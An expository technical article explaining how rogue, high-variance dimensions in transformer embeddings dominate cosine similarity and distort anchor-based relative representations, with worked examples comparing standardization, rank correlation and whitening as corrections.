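# Rogue dimensions in cosine similarity and anchor-based relative representations

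## Embeddings, cosine similarity and anchors

A neural network turns each input, such as a word, sentence or image, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Researchers usually measure how alike two inputs are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. In many transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, a few positions in the list, or dimensions, have averages far from zero and vary far more than the rest, and these largely determine the cosine similarity. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) named them rogue dimensions in *All Bark and No Bite*. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, proposed describing each input by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. Anything that distorts the cosine similarities therefore distorts this description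 too.

### Embeddings and their axes

An embedding is the vector, or list of numbers, that a network assigns to one input. The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each number, and papers in this field often call a single coordinate a dimension. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea to the 1950s, when the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues rated words on scales for pleasantness, intensity of emotion and degree of control. "Heartbreak", for example, is (2.5, 5.7, 3.6), and each number has a clear meaning. Word embeddings learned from text typically have between 50 and 1,000 coordinates, which have no clear interpretation.

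Older learned embeddings, such as word2vec, are static, meaning that each word has one vector wherever it occurs. Transformer language models such as BERT and GPT-2 compute a new vector for every occurrence, so "mouse" gets different vectors next to "cheese" and next to "keyboard". A contextual embedding is the vector that a language model assigns to a token (a word or a piece of one) or to a sentence in its context, at a given layer, or stage of the model's processing. The models that Timkey and van Schijndel studied have 12 such layers plus a static input layer, and each layer's vectors have 768 coordinates.

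Coordinates only make sense relative to axes. A surveyor who puts a church 3 km east and 4 km north of a crossroads could turn the grid and get two other numbers, and the church would still be 5 km away. A set of axes for a space is a basis. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates of the embeddings and leaves lengths, distances and angles as they were. In matrix form, a rotation or reflection multiplies each vector by a matrix Q for which QᵀQ = I, and so

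(Qu) · (Qv) = uᵀQᵀQv = u · v

where u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … . Anything computed purely from dot products is therefore basis-free: it has the same value whichever way the axes point. A remark about "coordinate 667" is another matter. It holds in one particular basis, the one in which the network stores its numbers.

### Cosine similarity

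Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here ‖u‖, the length of u, is the square root of u · u. The result equals the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Much of cosine similarity's appeal comes from dividing by the vectors' lengths. In the simplest word vectors, each coordinate counts how often another word appears nearby, so frequent words have long vectors, and their raw dot products tend to be larger regardless of meaning. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with counts for the neighbours "pie", "data" and "computer". "Cherry" is (442, 8, 2), "digital" is (5, 1683, 1670) and "information" is (5, 3982, 3325). The "information" vector is more than twice as long as the "digital" vector,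 but the cosine between them is 0.996, compared with 0.018 between "information" and "cherry".

Researchers carried cosine similarity over to learned embeddings, on the view that a vector's direction matters more than its length. It worked well at first, since cosines between static embeddings track human judgments of word similarity closely enough that few people had reason to look for another metric. Jurafsky and Martin still describe cosine as by far the most common similarity metric. In *Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Ai (2026) calls it the standard metric but argues for a replacement.

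*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) points out that the plain dot product sometimes works better than cosine similarity in practice, and shows that training can determine the dot products of embeddings while leaving their cosines almost arbitrary. In that case the cosine formula is sound, and the problem is what training leaves undetermined. Rogue dimensions raise a similar difficulty, because it also lies in the vectors given to the formula.

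### Describing an input by its anchors

Training the same network twice on the same data produces two different sets of embeddings, because the random starting weights and the order of the training examples differ. Moschella and colleagues illustrate this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input through a narrow middle layer and is trained to reconstruct it. They trained one several times on images of handwritten digits, with a middle layer only two numbers wide so that the embeddings could be plotted directly. Each run produced a similar picture in a different orientation, with the distances between points roughly preserved.

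They found the same with wider middle layers, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most. The resulting pictures matched when they ran the analysis separately on each network's embeddings, but not when they applied the first network's directions to the others. All the networks shared the same arrangement, and only its orientation in the coordinates differed.

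This makes it harder to compare networks or reuse parts of them. A classifier trained on one network's coordinates produces meaningless output when given another's, even if the two networks have learned much the same thing.

Relative representations get round the problem by dropping the coordinates. The procedure has three steps.

1. Choose a set of inputs to serve as anchors. An anchor is a reference input whose embedding serves as a point of comparison for all the others. Moschella and colleagues mostly drew theirs at random from the training data, a few hundred at a time.
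2. Run the anchors through the network to get their embeddings, a₁, a₂, …, aₖ.
3. For any input x with embedding e, compute the cosine similarity of e to each anchor, and use the list of results in place of e:

r(x) = (cos(e, a₁), cos(e, a₂), …, cos(e, aₖ))

The relative representation of x is the list of its cosine similarities to the anchors. A two-dimensional example shows why this helps. Suppose one network places two anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and an input at (3, 4). The cosines are 0.6 and 0.8. A second network has learned the same arrangement rotated by 90 degrees, so its anchors are at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the input is at (−4, 3). Every vector has changed, but the cosines are still 0.6 and 0.8. Doubling the size of the second arrangement wouldn't change them either.

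The list has one entry per anchor, whatever the width of the network, so embeddings with 384 coordinates can be compared directly with embeddings with 768. The anchors have to be varied, because a single anchor, or the same one repeated, reduces the representation to one number. Moschella and colleagues compared choosing anchors at random with spreading them as far apart as possible, taking the words nearest to cluster centres, and taking frequent words. All four methods gave comparable results, which is why random choice became the default.

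Relative representations from two networks can be compared even when the networks take different kinds of input, as long as they use parallel anchors, which are pairs of corresponding items such as an English product review and its French translation. The English network embeds the English review in each pair, and the French network embeds the translation. If the pairs stay in the same order, entry 17 in an English relative representation and entry 17 in a French one measure similarity to the same review.

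Relative representations are mainly used for stitching, which means joining the encoder of one model (the part that produces embeddings) to the decoder or classifier of another. Earlier researchers trained a small connecting layer between the two parts. Zero-shot stitching needs no such layer, because a classifier trained on relative representations from one encoder is used unchanged on those from a different encoder. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) observes that the decoder must still learn to read relative representations once beforehand, so "zero-shot" describes only the joining. In the original text-classification tests, stitching with ordinary coordinates did about as well as guessing, and stitching with relative representations did far better.

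### The assumption about angles

The method rests on an assumption about what retraining does. In plain words, a network trained again, from a different random start, will arrange its embeddings so that the angle between any two inputs is the same as before. In symbols, if retraining moves each embedding e to a new position Te, then

∠(eᵢ, eⱼ) = ∠(Teᵢ, Teⱼ) for every pair of inputs i and j.

Rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings meet this condition, but a stretch along one axis does not. Moschella and colleagues concede that the assumption might seem too restrictive. They defend it with experiments and do not claim to have derived it.

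In one test, Moschella and colleagues compared two static word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, on about 20,000 words with 300 parallel anchors. The average cosine between a word's two vectors was 0.01 with the original coordinates and 0.86 with relative representations. The higher cosine is weak evidence on its own, because two lists made up mostly of positive numbers can have a high cosine anyway. The ranking is better evidence. The closest match to a word's relative representation in the other embedding was usually the same word (a mean reciprocal rank of 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, where 1 is perfect). The ten nearest neighbours agreed much less, with an average overlap score of 0.34 to 0.39 out of 1, which Moschella and colleagues attribute to real differences in meaning between the two embeddings.

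So the angles were preserved well enough to identify a word, at least for static embeddings. Static embeddings are also the easy case, because no single coordinate dominates in the static models that Timkey and van Schijndel examined. The evidence for transformers comes mainly from stitching tests such as the text-classification ones mentioned above.

Moschella and colleagues point out a gap in the assumption, which is that cosine similarity is not invariant to translation. Adding the same vector to every embedding changes the angles between them, because those angles are measured from the origin. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and have a cosine of 0. Adding (10, 0) to both gives (11, 0) and (10, 1), which have a cosine of about 0.995, although the distance between them has not changed.

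They set the problem aside because networks commonly contain normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through and tend to center the space on the origin. This argument is weaker for transformers, which usually use layer normalization. Layer normalization subtracts the average across the coordinates of a single vector, whereas centering the embeddings would require subtracting each coordinate's own average across all inputs. It then applies a learned scale and shift to every coordinate. One coordinate can therefore still have a large average across inputs.

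In *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026) warn that separately trained spaces may differ by a translation, or by a stretch that is stronger in some directions than others, as well as by a rotation. Either of the first two can make cosine similarity unstable. They still describe each input by its similarities to anchors, but they replace cosine with another measure. Their anchors are weighted averages of many embeddings, with learned weights, rather than randomly chosen inputs.

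### Anisotropy and rogue dimensions

Signs that transformer embeddings are badly off-center appeared before anyone proposed anchors. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured their anisotropy, or how unevenly they spread over directions, by averaging the cosine similarity of randomly chosen words. If the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer. Ethayarajh described the embeddings as occupying a narrow cone. This is awkward for relative representations because every input then has a similarity close to 1 to every anchor, and inputs can be told apart only by small differences in those similarities.

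Timkey and van Schijndel traced the cone to very few coordinates. They define a rogue dimension as a coordinate centered far from the origin and with disproportionately high variance. Other authors use the term "outlier dimensions" or, for a closely related phenomenon, "massive activations". For example, in the final layer of XLNet, a transformer language model from 2019, coordinate 667 has an average value of 180, while the other 767 coordinates average −0.084, with a standard deviation of 0.77.

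Cosine similarities in that layer are still basis-free. Rotating the axes spreads the 180 over many coordinates but leaves every similarity to every anchor unchanged, so the relative representation has the invariance that Moschella and colleagues wanted. It also retains the effect of coordinate 667 on those similarities. If a few axes determine the similarities, it is unclear what similarities to anchors describe.

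## How one large dimension takes over cosine similarity

Cosine similarity multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors, so a coordinate with large values dominates the result even though the formula gives every coordinate the same weight.

### One term per coordinate

Timkey and van Schijndel write the cosine as a sum with one term for each coordinate:

cos(u, v) = Σᵢ uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The i-th term is the contribution of coordinate i. Every term has the same denominator, so each contribution is proportional to uᵢvᵢ. If one coordinate is ten times as large as another in both vectors, its contribution is a hundred times as large.

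In a simple example, two vectors have 768 coordinates each. One coordinate is 180 in both, the average of XLNet's coordinate 667, and each of the others is 1 or −1. The large coordinate adds 32,400 to the dot product, while the other 767 together add between −767 and 767. The large coordinate supplies about 98% of the cosine when all the others match, and the cosine is still 0.95 when all the others have opposite signs.

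Averaging a coordinate's contribution over many random pairs gives its share of the anisotropy. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate accounts for more than 99%. A coordinate with a large share also determines which pairs rank as most similar only if its value changes from one input to the next.

### A constant offset

Suppose the first coordinate has the same value m in every embedding, so that u = (m, u′) and v = (m, v′), where u′ and v′ are the remaining coordinates. If m is large compared with the rest, then

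cos(u, v) ≈ 1 − ‖u′ − v′‖² / 2m²

Every similarity is now close to 1, and a larger m brings it closer. But m is the same for all pairs, so the order of the similarities depends only on u′ and v′. For example, (1, 0) has cosines of 1, 0 and −1 with (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If every vector gets 100 as an extra first coordinate, the cosines become 1, 0.9999 and 0.9998, so their order stays the same but their range shrinks from 2 to 0.0002.

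Timkey and van Schijndel describe this case as adding a large constant to the cosine. That is roughly right, but m also enters the lengths in the denominator, so the order follows the straight-line distance between the remaining parts, not the angle between them. Distance and angle can give different orders when those parts differ in length. For example, with the offset in place, (1, 0) is more similar to (0, 1) than to (5, 0).

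Similarities in real models can be clustered almost this tightly. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports a standard deviation of only 0.003 in the cosines for 2,000 randomly sampled GPT-2 vectors. If a constant offset were the only cause, this would be easy to fix by subtracting the mean.

### Large variance

Now suppose the rogue coordinate averages zero but varies widely. Multiplying the rogue coordinates of two embeddings gives a large positive product if they have the same sign and a large negative one if they have opposite signs. These products cancel out across pairs, so the average cosine is near 0, even though the rogue coordinate largely determines each individual similarity.

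For two independently drawn embeddings u and v with zero mean and uncorrelated coordinates, the product uᵢvᵢ has variance σᵢ⁴, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of coordinate i. A coordinate with ten times the standard deviation of another therefore adds 10,000 times as much variance to the dot product. If one coordinate out of 768 has ten times the standard deviation of the rest, it accounts for about 12% of the variance of the embeddings but 93% of the variance of their dot products. Dividing by the embeddings' lengths to get cosine similarity lowers the 93% only a little.

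Average cosine similarity, the usual measure of anisotropy, does not detect uneven variance across dimensions. Over random pairs, it equals the squared length of the average unit vector, so it reflects where the embeddings point on average, not how they spread. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with three clouds of points centered on the origin, whose variance is 1 along one axis and 1, 3 or 75 along the other. By average cosine similarity, all three are perfectly even. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) also warns that the average approaches 1 when the mean is far from the origin and is 0 for zero-mean data, whatever the shape of the cloud.

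Some evidence suggests that variance does more damage than the offset in practice. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other similarity measures on 19 text encoders and seven labelled datasets. The margin by which the best alternative beat cosine had a correlation of 0.95 with the share of variance in an encoder's most variable coordinate, and 0.69 with the average cosine of random pairs. Much of the difference between these correlations comes from GPT-2, an extreme case with 41% of its variance in one coordinate, and the correlations are closer when computed on ranks.

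### A worked example

Rogue dimensions have an offset and a large variance at once. Cosine ignores length, so each vector can be divided by its own rogue value without changing the result. If the rogue values u₁ and v₁ are positive and much larger than everything else, the earlier approximation becomes

cos(u, v) ≈ 1 − ½ ‖u′/u₁ − v′/v₁‖²

Cosine similarity then shrinks the remaining coordinates by a different factor in each vector before comparing them, so variance in the rogue coordinate changes the order.

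Consider embeddings with three coordinates. The first is rogue, the second records meaning, and the third, which is 0 throughout, stands for everything else. The input is x = (10, 1, 0). Anchors a = (12, 1, 0) and c = (3, 1, 0) have the same meaning as x, and anchor b = (12, −1, 0) has the opposite meaning. For b the calculation is

cos(x, b) = (10 × 12 + 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √145) = 119 / 121.02 ≈ 0.983

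| Anchor | Meaning | Rogue contribution | Meaning contribution | Raw cosine with x | Centered anchor | Centered cosine with x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (12, 1, 0) | same | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.9999 | (3, 1, 0) | 0.894 |
| b = (12, −1, 0) | opposite | 0.992 | −0.008 | 0.983 | (3, −1, 0) | 0.447 |
| c = (3, 1, 0) | same | 0.944 | 0.031 | 0.975 | (−6, 1, 0) | −0.581 |

The opposite-meaning anchor b ranks above the same-meaning anchor c because its ratio of meaning coordinate to rogue coordinate is closer to x's. The ratio is 0.1 for x, −0.083 for b and 0.333 for c. Anchor c has the same meaning coordinate as x, but its small rogue coordinate makes its ratio much larger.

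Suppose the mean embedding over a large corpus is (9, 0, 0). Subtracting it turns x into (1, 1, 0) and gives the last two columns of the table. Centering widens the range of the cosines from about 0.02 to about 1.5, but b still ranks above c, and the gap between them grows from 0.008 to more than 1. The rogue value of x is slightly above average and that of c is far below it, so their product after centering is −6, which outweighs the +1 from their shared meaning.

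Centering didn't remove the first coordinate's influence because the coordinate varied from vector to vector, and subtracting a mean doesn't change a variance. If it had been the same in every vector, centering would have set it to zero and left only the coordinates that carry meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same effect in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions still drove the variation in cosine similarity after centering.

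The example is deliberately extreme, since a single coordinate carries all the meaning. In a real embedding, hundreds of ordinary coordinates may shift the similarity in the same direction and together outweigh the rogue one. Whether they do depends on how much of the variance the rogue coordinate accounts for.

### Cosine as a correlation

Statisticians know this weakness from the Pearson correlation, the standard measure of how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line. Zhelezniak, Savkov and colleagues (2019), in *Correlation Coefficients and Semantic Textual Similarity*, treated the 300 coordinates of a word vector as 300 observations of one variable. They then compared two words by correlating their observations:

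r(u, v) = Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / ( √Σᵢ (uᵢ − ū)² × √Σᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)² )

Here ū is the average of u's own coordinates. If ū and v̄ are both zero, the formula reduces to cosine similarity. In three common static embeddings (GloVe, fastText and word2vec), only 0.03% of these averages exceed 0.05 in magnitude, so the cosine between two such vectors is in effect their Pearson correlation. The match carries over to transformers. Across Parupudi's 19 encoders, replacing cosine with correlation changed the agreement with the labels by at most 0.0002.

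Like layer normalization, Pearson correlation subtracts each vector's own mean, so it doesn't remove a rogue dimension's offset. In the worked example, x's correlations with a, b and c are 0.9999, 0.987 and 0.971, so b still outranks c.

In a Pearson correlation, a single extreme observation, such as a rogue coordinate, can hide the association among all the others or produce a strong correlation where there is none. Zhelezniak and colleagues found heavy outliers in GloVe vectors and far fewer in word2vec. In each of nine word-similarity datasets, a normality test rejected at least 84% of the GloVe vectors and at most 8% of the word2vec vectors. They concluded that cosine similarity suits word2vec but not GloVe. *Correlations between Word Vector Sets* (2019) gives further evidence that outliers disrupt measures that compare whole sets of word vectors, and finds that clipping the extreme values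 helps.

### From cosines to anchor lists

Every entry in a relative representation is a cosine, so every entry contains a rogue term. Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, write the calculation for many inputs at once as a matrix product:

R = XAᵀ

Each row of X is an input and each row of A is an anchor, all rescaled to length 1. Let p be the column of X that holds the inputs' rogue values, q the matching column of A, and X′ and A′ the remaining columns. Then

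R = pqᵀ + X′A′ᵀ

The rogue part of each input's row is the fixed pattern q multiplied by that input's rogue value, so it always lies along the same line. If the rogue part is large, the rows differ mostly along that line, however many entries they have.

Adding anchors makes q longer but brings in no new information about the rogue values, which remain one number per input. It doesn't dilute them either. The dot product of two relative representations is

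r(x) · r(y) = xᵀ(AᵀA)y

where x and y are the unit-length embeddings. With k random anchors, AᵀA divided by k settles towards a fixed matrix as k grows. For centered embeddings this matrix is the covariance matrix of the unit-length vectors, which has large entries exactly where the embeddings vary most. The relative representation in effect applies each coordinate's variance twice. In the earlier case of one coordinate with ten times the standard deviation of the other 767, its share of the variance rises from about 12% in the embeddings to about 93% in the anchor lists. More anchors only estimate this skewed weighting more precisely.

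In the small example, the ranking error carries over to the lists of cosine similarities to a, b and c. The list for x is (0.9999, 0.983, 0.975). An input at (10, −1, 0), with the opposite meaning and the same rogue value, has the list (0.983, 0.9999, 0.913). An input at (3, 1, 0), with the same meaning and a smaller rogue value, has (0.972, 0.919, 1). The straight-line distance from x's list to the opposite-meaning input's list is 0.067, compared with 0.074 to the same-meaning input's list. A classifier that relies on these distances would wrongly group x with the opposite-meaning input.

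Maiorca and colleagues center the embeddings because they work with pretrained models and cannot assume that training has already done so. Centering removes the offset but leaves the variance unchanged. They also discard anchors that point in nearly the same or nearly opposite directions, since randomly drawn anchors can be highly correlated. Better anchors appear to help little when similarity is measured by cosine. When Svendsen and colleagues replaced random anchors with learned ones, results with cosine stayed about the same at every number of anchors they tried. In their comparison of two image transformers, the cosine similarities to random anchors had a standard deviation of only 0.067.

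### When two encoders have different rogue dimensions

If two encoders had the same rogue dimension, driven by the same inputs, their anchor lists would be distorted in the same way, and stitching might still work. But training doesn't guarantee this. Multiplying one layer's output by an invertible matrix and undoing the change in the next layer's weights can even alter a network's cosines without altering its final output. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) applied such transformations to networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and found that cosines and nearest neighbours changed more when the transformation stretched the space more unevenly. *Relative Representations* (2024), a follow-up study, points out that the original relative representation does not protect against these changes.

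The rogue dimensions of two encoders may also respond to different features of the input. Depending on the model, the rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel studied were particularly sensitive to the first position in the input, the full stop, or both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 for tokens elsewhere.

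Suppose two encoders, P and Q, differ only in their rogue coordinate. In P, it is 12 for the first token of a text and 3 for any other. In Q, it is 12 for a token containing a full stop and 3 for any other. The input is "Doctor" at the start of a text. One anchor is "Patient", also at the start of a text, which has the opposite value to "Doctor" on the meaning coordinate. The other is "Dr." in mid-sentence, which has the same value as "Doctor" on that coordinate.

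| Encoder | "Doctor" | "Patient" | "Dr." | Anchor list for "Doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (position) | (12, 1, 0) | (12, −1, 0) | (3, 1, 0) | (0.986, 0.972) |
| Q (punctuation) | (3, 1, 0) | (3, −1, 0) | (12, 1, 0) | (0.800, 0.972) |

In P the word is closer to "Patient", and in Q it is closer to "Dr.". A classifier trained on P's lists would receive a different description of the same word from Q, even though both encoders encode the same meaning. The assumption that retraining preserves angles fails here, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* names violated geometric assumptions as a known cause of poor results. Timkey and van Schijndel did not compare anchor lists across models, so their findings make such a mismatch plausible but don't show how often it occurs.

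Rescaling the axes can reduce the disagreement by bringing the rogue coordinate down to the size of the others, but it cannot turn a coordinate that tracks position into one that tracks punctuation.

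## What standardization, whitening and ranks each leave unchanged

Published corrections for rogue dimensions include rescaling each axis, ranking the coordinates, rescaling along directions found from the data, and deleting the most variable directions. They differ mainly in their invariances, which are the transformations that leave a measure's value unchanged. Anchor lists carry over between two encoders only if the similarity measure is invariant to any rotation, shift or stretch that separates their spaces. But invariance can also remove useful information, because a difference that doesn't change the measure can't help tell items apart.

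| Measure | Formula | Transformations that leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | x · a / (‖x‖ ‖a‖) | rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |
| Standardized cosine | cosine of S⁻¹(x − μ) and S⁻¹(a − μ) | shifts, reordering of the axes, separate rescaling of each axis |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of rank(x) and rank(a) | reordering of the axes, any increasing function applied to all coordinates of a vector |
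| Whitened inner product | (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μ) | any invertible affine map |
| All-but-the-top | cosine after centering and removing the leading principal components | shifts, rotation, reflection, uniform scaling |

Here x is an input and a is an anchor. The mean embedding μ, the diagonal matrix S of standard deviations and the covariance matrix C come from a reference sample of embeddings. An affine map is a linear map followed by a shift.

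### Rescaling each axis

Standardization subtracts the mean embedding and then divides each coordinate by its own standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Standardization gives every coordinate mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The earlier example had 768 uncorrelated coordinates, one with ten times the standard deviation of the rest. Standardizing them reduces that coordinate's share of the variance in dot products from 93% to 1/768, or 0.13%.

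In the worked example, the input was x = (10, 1, 0) and the mean was (9, 0, 0). Anchors a and c had the same meaning as x, and b had the opposite meaning. Suppose the coordinates are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1. Standardization turns x into (1/3, 1, 0), and the anchors become a = (1, 1, 0), b = (1, −1, 0) and c = (−2, 1, 0). For c the calculation is

cos(x, c) = (1/3 × (−2) + 1 × 1) / (√(10/9) × √5) = 0.333 / 2.357 ≈ 0.141

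The cosines with a and b are 0.894 and −0.447. Anchor c now ranks above b, as it should, whereas it ranked below b after centering alone.

*Relative Representations*, the follow-up study mentioned earlier, standardizes embeddings before comparing them with anchors and proves which changes of coordinates this removes. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the axes, let D be a diagonal matrix that multiplies each axis by its own nonzero factor, and let h be any vector. Suppose a second encoder moves every embedding z of the first, including the anchors and the reference sample, to

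z′ = DPz + h

The study's Proposition 3.1 states that the standardized anchor lists are then identical in the two spaces. The proof has four steps.

1. The new mean is μ′ = DPμ + h, so the shift cancels and z′ − μ′ = DP(z − μ).
2. Reordering the axes reorders the standard deviations, and D multiplies them. If all the factors in D are positive, the new matrix of standard deviations is S′ = DPSPᵀ.
3. The inverse of S′ is PS⁻¹PᵀD⁻¹. The new standardized embedding is therefore PS⁻¹PᵀD⁻¹DP(z − μ), which simplifies to PS⁻¹(z − μ) because D⁻¹D and PᵀP are both the identity.
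4. This is the old standardized embedding with its coordinates reordered. The same reordering applies to every anchor, so no cosine changes.

The published proof does not address negative factors in D. Standard deviations are never negative, so dividing by them does not remove a minus sign. The minus sign flips the same coordinate in the input and in every anchor, which is a reflection and does not change the cosines.

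The study uses these transformations because the next layer's weights can undo some changes to a layer's output. After ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, those changes are reordering the axes and rescaling them by positive factors. The theorem behind this covers multi-layer perceptrons, the simplest layered networks, so it doesn't directly describe every layer of a transformer.

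The original relative representation is already invariant to reordering the dimensions, because a reordering is a special case of a rotation or reflection. Standardizing the dimensions first adds invariance to rescaling them by different amounts, but removes invariance to most rotations.

### Replacing values with ranks

Spearman correlation also works coordinate by coordinate. It ranks the coordinates within each vector, then computes the Pearson correlation between the two vectors' ranks. Zhelezniak and colleagues recommend it for word vectors with heavy outliers, because the largest of 768 coordinates gets rank 768 whether its value is 5 or 180.

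This puts a ceiling on the influence of any one coordinate. With d coordinates and no ties, the most that one of them can contribute to the correlation is

3(d − 1) / (d(d + 1))

For d = 768, a dimension at the top or bottom rank has a share of 0.0039, about three times the average of 1/768. In the earlier example, the coordinate of 180 supplied about 98% of the cosine. Timkey and van Schijndel point out that rogue dimensions will still tend to occupy the top or bottom ranks, so they keep roughly this threefold weight.

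Spearman correlation is practical because it needs only the two vectors, not a mean or standard deviation from a corpus. For the same reason, it doesn't remove each coordinate's average across inputs. Ranking limits the influence of a few extreme coordinates but leaves moderate offsets in many others. Suppose the averages differ between coordinates by as much as each coordinate varies across inputs, and that all these quantities are normally distributed. Two unrelated embeddings then have a rank correlation of about 0.48 because they share a pattern of high and low averages.

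In the worked example, ranks give the right order even without centering. The rank correlation with x is 1 for both a and c, and 0.5 for b. Three coordinates are far too few for a realistic rank correlation, but they are enough to show the effect of rotating the axes.

### Turning the axes

Rotate the first two axes of the example by 45 degrees, which mixes the rogue coordinate with the meaning coordinate. An embedding with centered coordinates (p, q, r) now has the coordinates

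((p + q)/√2, (q − p)/√2, r)

The old coordinates were uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 1, so both new coordinates have a variance of (9 + 1)/2 = 5. Standardization divides both coordinates by √5. The third coordinate is 0 in all four vectors, so every vector shrinks by the same factor and no angle changes. The cosines return to the values that centering alone gave, 0.894, 0.447 and −0.581, and b again ranks above c.

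Rank correlation also fails to distinguish the same meaning from the opposite one, because after the turn the coordinates of x and all three anchors fall in the same order, which makes every rank correlation 1.

Turning the axes clockwise by only 10 degrees again produces the wrong order, with standardized cosines of −0.117 for b and −0.279 for c. The turn gives the first two coordinates a correlation of 0.41. Standardization equalizes their variances but doesn't change this correlation.

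Standardization can leave one direction dominant even in high-dimensional spaces. Suppose that one direction in a 768-dimensional space has 100 times the variance of every direction orthogonal to it. If it lies along an axis, standardization makes its variance equal to that of the others. If it is spread evenly over all 768 axes, each coordinate has a variance of (100 + 767)/768, or about 1.13. Standardization then divides every coordinate by the same standard deviation, about 1.06, so the direction still has 100 times the variance of the others.

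A large direction distorts cosine similarity equally whether or not it lies along an axis, but standardization corrects the distortion only when the direction is axis-aligned. If standardization works on transformers, it must be partly because training puts their large directions on or near the axes, which the formula does not guarantee.

### Can reordering stand in for rotation?

*Relative Representations* defends giving up invariance to rotation by arguing that, in high dimensions, rotating a vector has nearly the same effect as reordering its coordinates. A measure that is invariant to reordering would then be approximately invariant to rotation too. The argument relies on a theorem from Barvinok's *Approximating orthogonal matrices by permutation matrices* (2005).

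Barvinok draws a vector x from the standard normal distribution in n dimensions and applies a rotation U to get Ux. He then reorders the coordinates of x so that its smallest value is where Ux has its smallest, its second smallest is where Ux has its second smallest, and so on. The distance between Ux and the reordered x is typically of order ln n at most, while both vectors have length about √n, so the relative error shrinks at least as fast as (ln n)/√n. At n = 768, the width of BERT or GPT-2, that ratio is 0.24, multiplied by a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified, so the theorem does not guarantee a small error for these models.

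The theorem is also too weak to support the argument. A rotated standard normal vector is again standard normal, and two long samples from the same distribution have nearly the same values once sorted, so the rotated vector is close to a reordering of the original. But two unrelated standard normal vectors are also close to reorderings of each other, so this closeness gives no information about whether the angle between an input and an anchor has been preserved.

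The proof of Proposition 3.1 needs a single permutation for the input, the anchors and the reference sample, but Barvinok notes that the permutation varies with the vector. Reordering the input's coordinates one way and an anchor's another can change their cosine a great deal. *Relative Representations* acknowledges that the permutation varies but still concludes that the invariance approximately holds.

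Rogue dimensions also violate the assumption of normality. If a vector has 180 in one coordinate and 0 in the other 767, a rotation can spread it evenly, giving about 6.5 in every coordinate. Reordering the original vector's coordinates only moves the 180 to another position, and the cosine between the rotated vector and any reordering is 0.036.

If the embeddings had independent coordinates with equal variances, standardization would divide every coordinate by the same number, and the standardized cosine would be exactly invariant to rotation. The approximation is needed only when variances differ, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. Any gains from standardized anchors in stitching therefore need another explanation, such as large directions that already lie along the axes.

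*Relative Representations* ends by calling invariance to all rotations and all rescalings an open challenge. For linear maps, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, had already worked out what such a measure would have to ignore. Every invertible matrix A can be written as

A = UKVᵀ

where U and V are rotations or reflections and K is diagonal. Applying A amounts to a rotation or reflection, then a separate rescaling of each axis, then another rotation or reflection. A measure that ignores each of these steps ignores every invertible linear map.

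### Whitening

Whitening provides this invariance. It centers the embeddings and then applies a linear map that makes their covariance matrix the identity. Every direction then has a variance of 1, whether or not it lies along an axis, and no two coordinates are correlated. Svendsen and colleagues compare an input with an anchor by taking the dot product of the two whitened vectors:

s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μ)

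The inner product of two whitened vectors isn't divided by their lengths, so it also reflects how far each vector lies from the mean. One argument for keeping the lengths is that they can carry useful information. Dividing by them would give a whitened cosine with the same invariance to affine maps.

The proof takes three lines. Suppose a second encoder moves every embedding x to x′ = Ax + h and every anchor a to a′ = Aa + h, where A is invertible. The mean becomes Aμ + h, the covariance matrix becomes ACAᵀ, and

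(x′ − μ′)ᵀ (ACAᵀ)⁻¹ (a′ − μ′)
= (x − μ)ᵀ Aᵀ (Aᵀ)⁻¹ C⁻¹ A⁻¹ A (a − μ)
= (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (a − μ)

Each copy of A meets its own inverse and cancels.

In the original axes of the worked example, C is diagonal with entries 9, 1 and 1, so whitening is the same as standardization. The whitened inner products are 4/3 for a, −2/3 for b and 1/3 for c. After the 45-degree turn, the first two coordinates each have a variance of 5, and their covariance is −4. Standardization leaves out this covariance, but whitening includes it through C⁻¹, so the whitened scores are still 4/3, −2/3 and 1/3.

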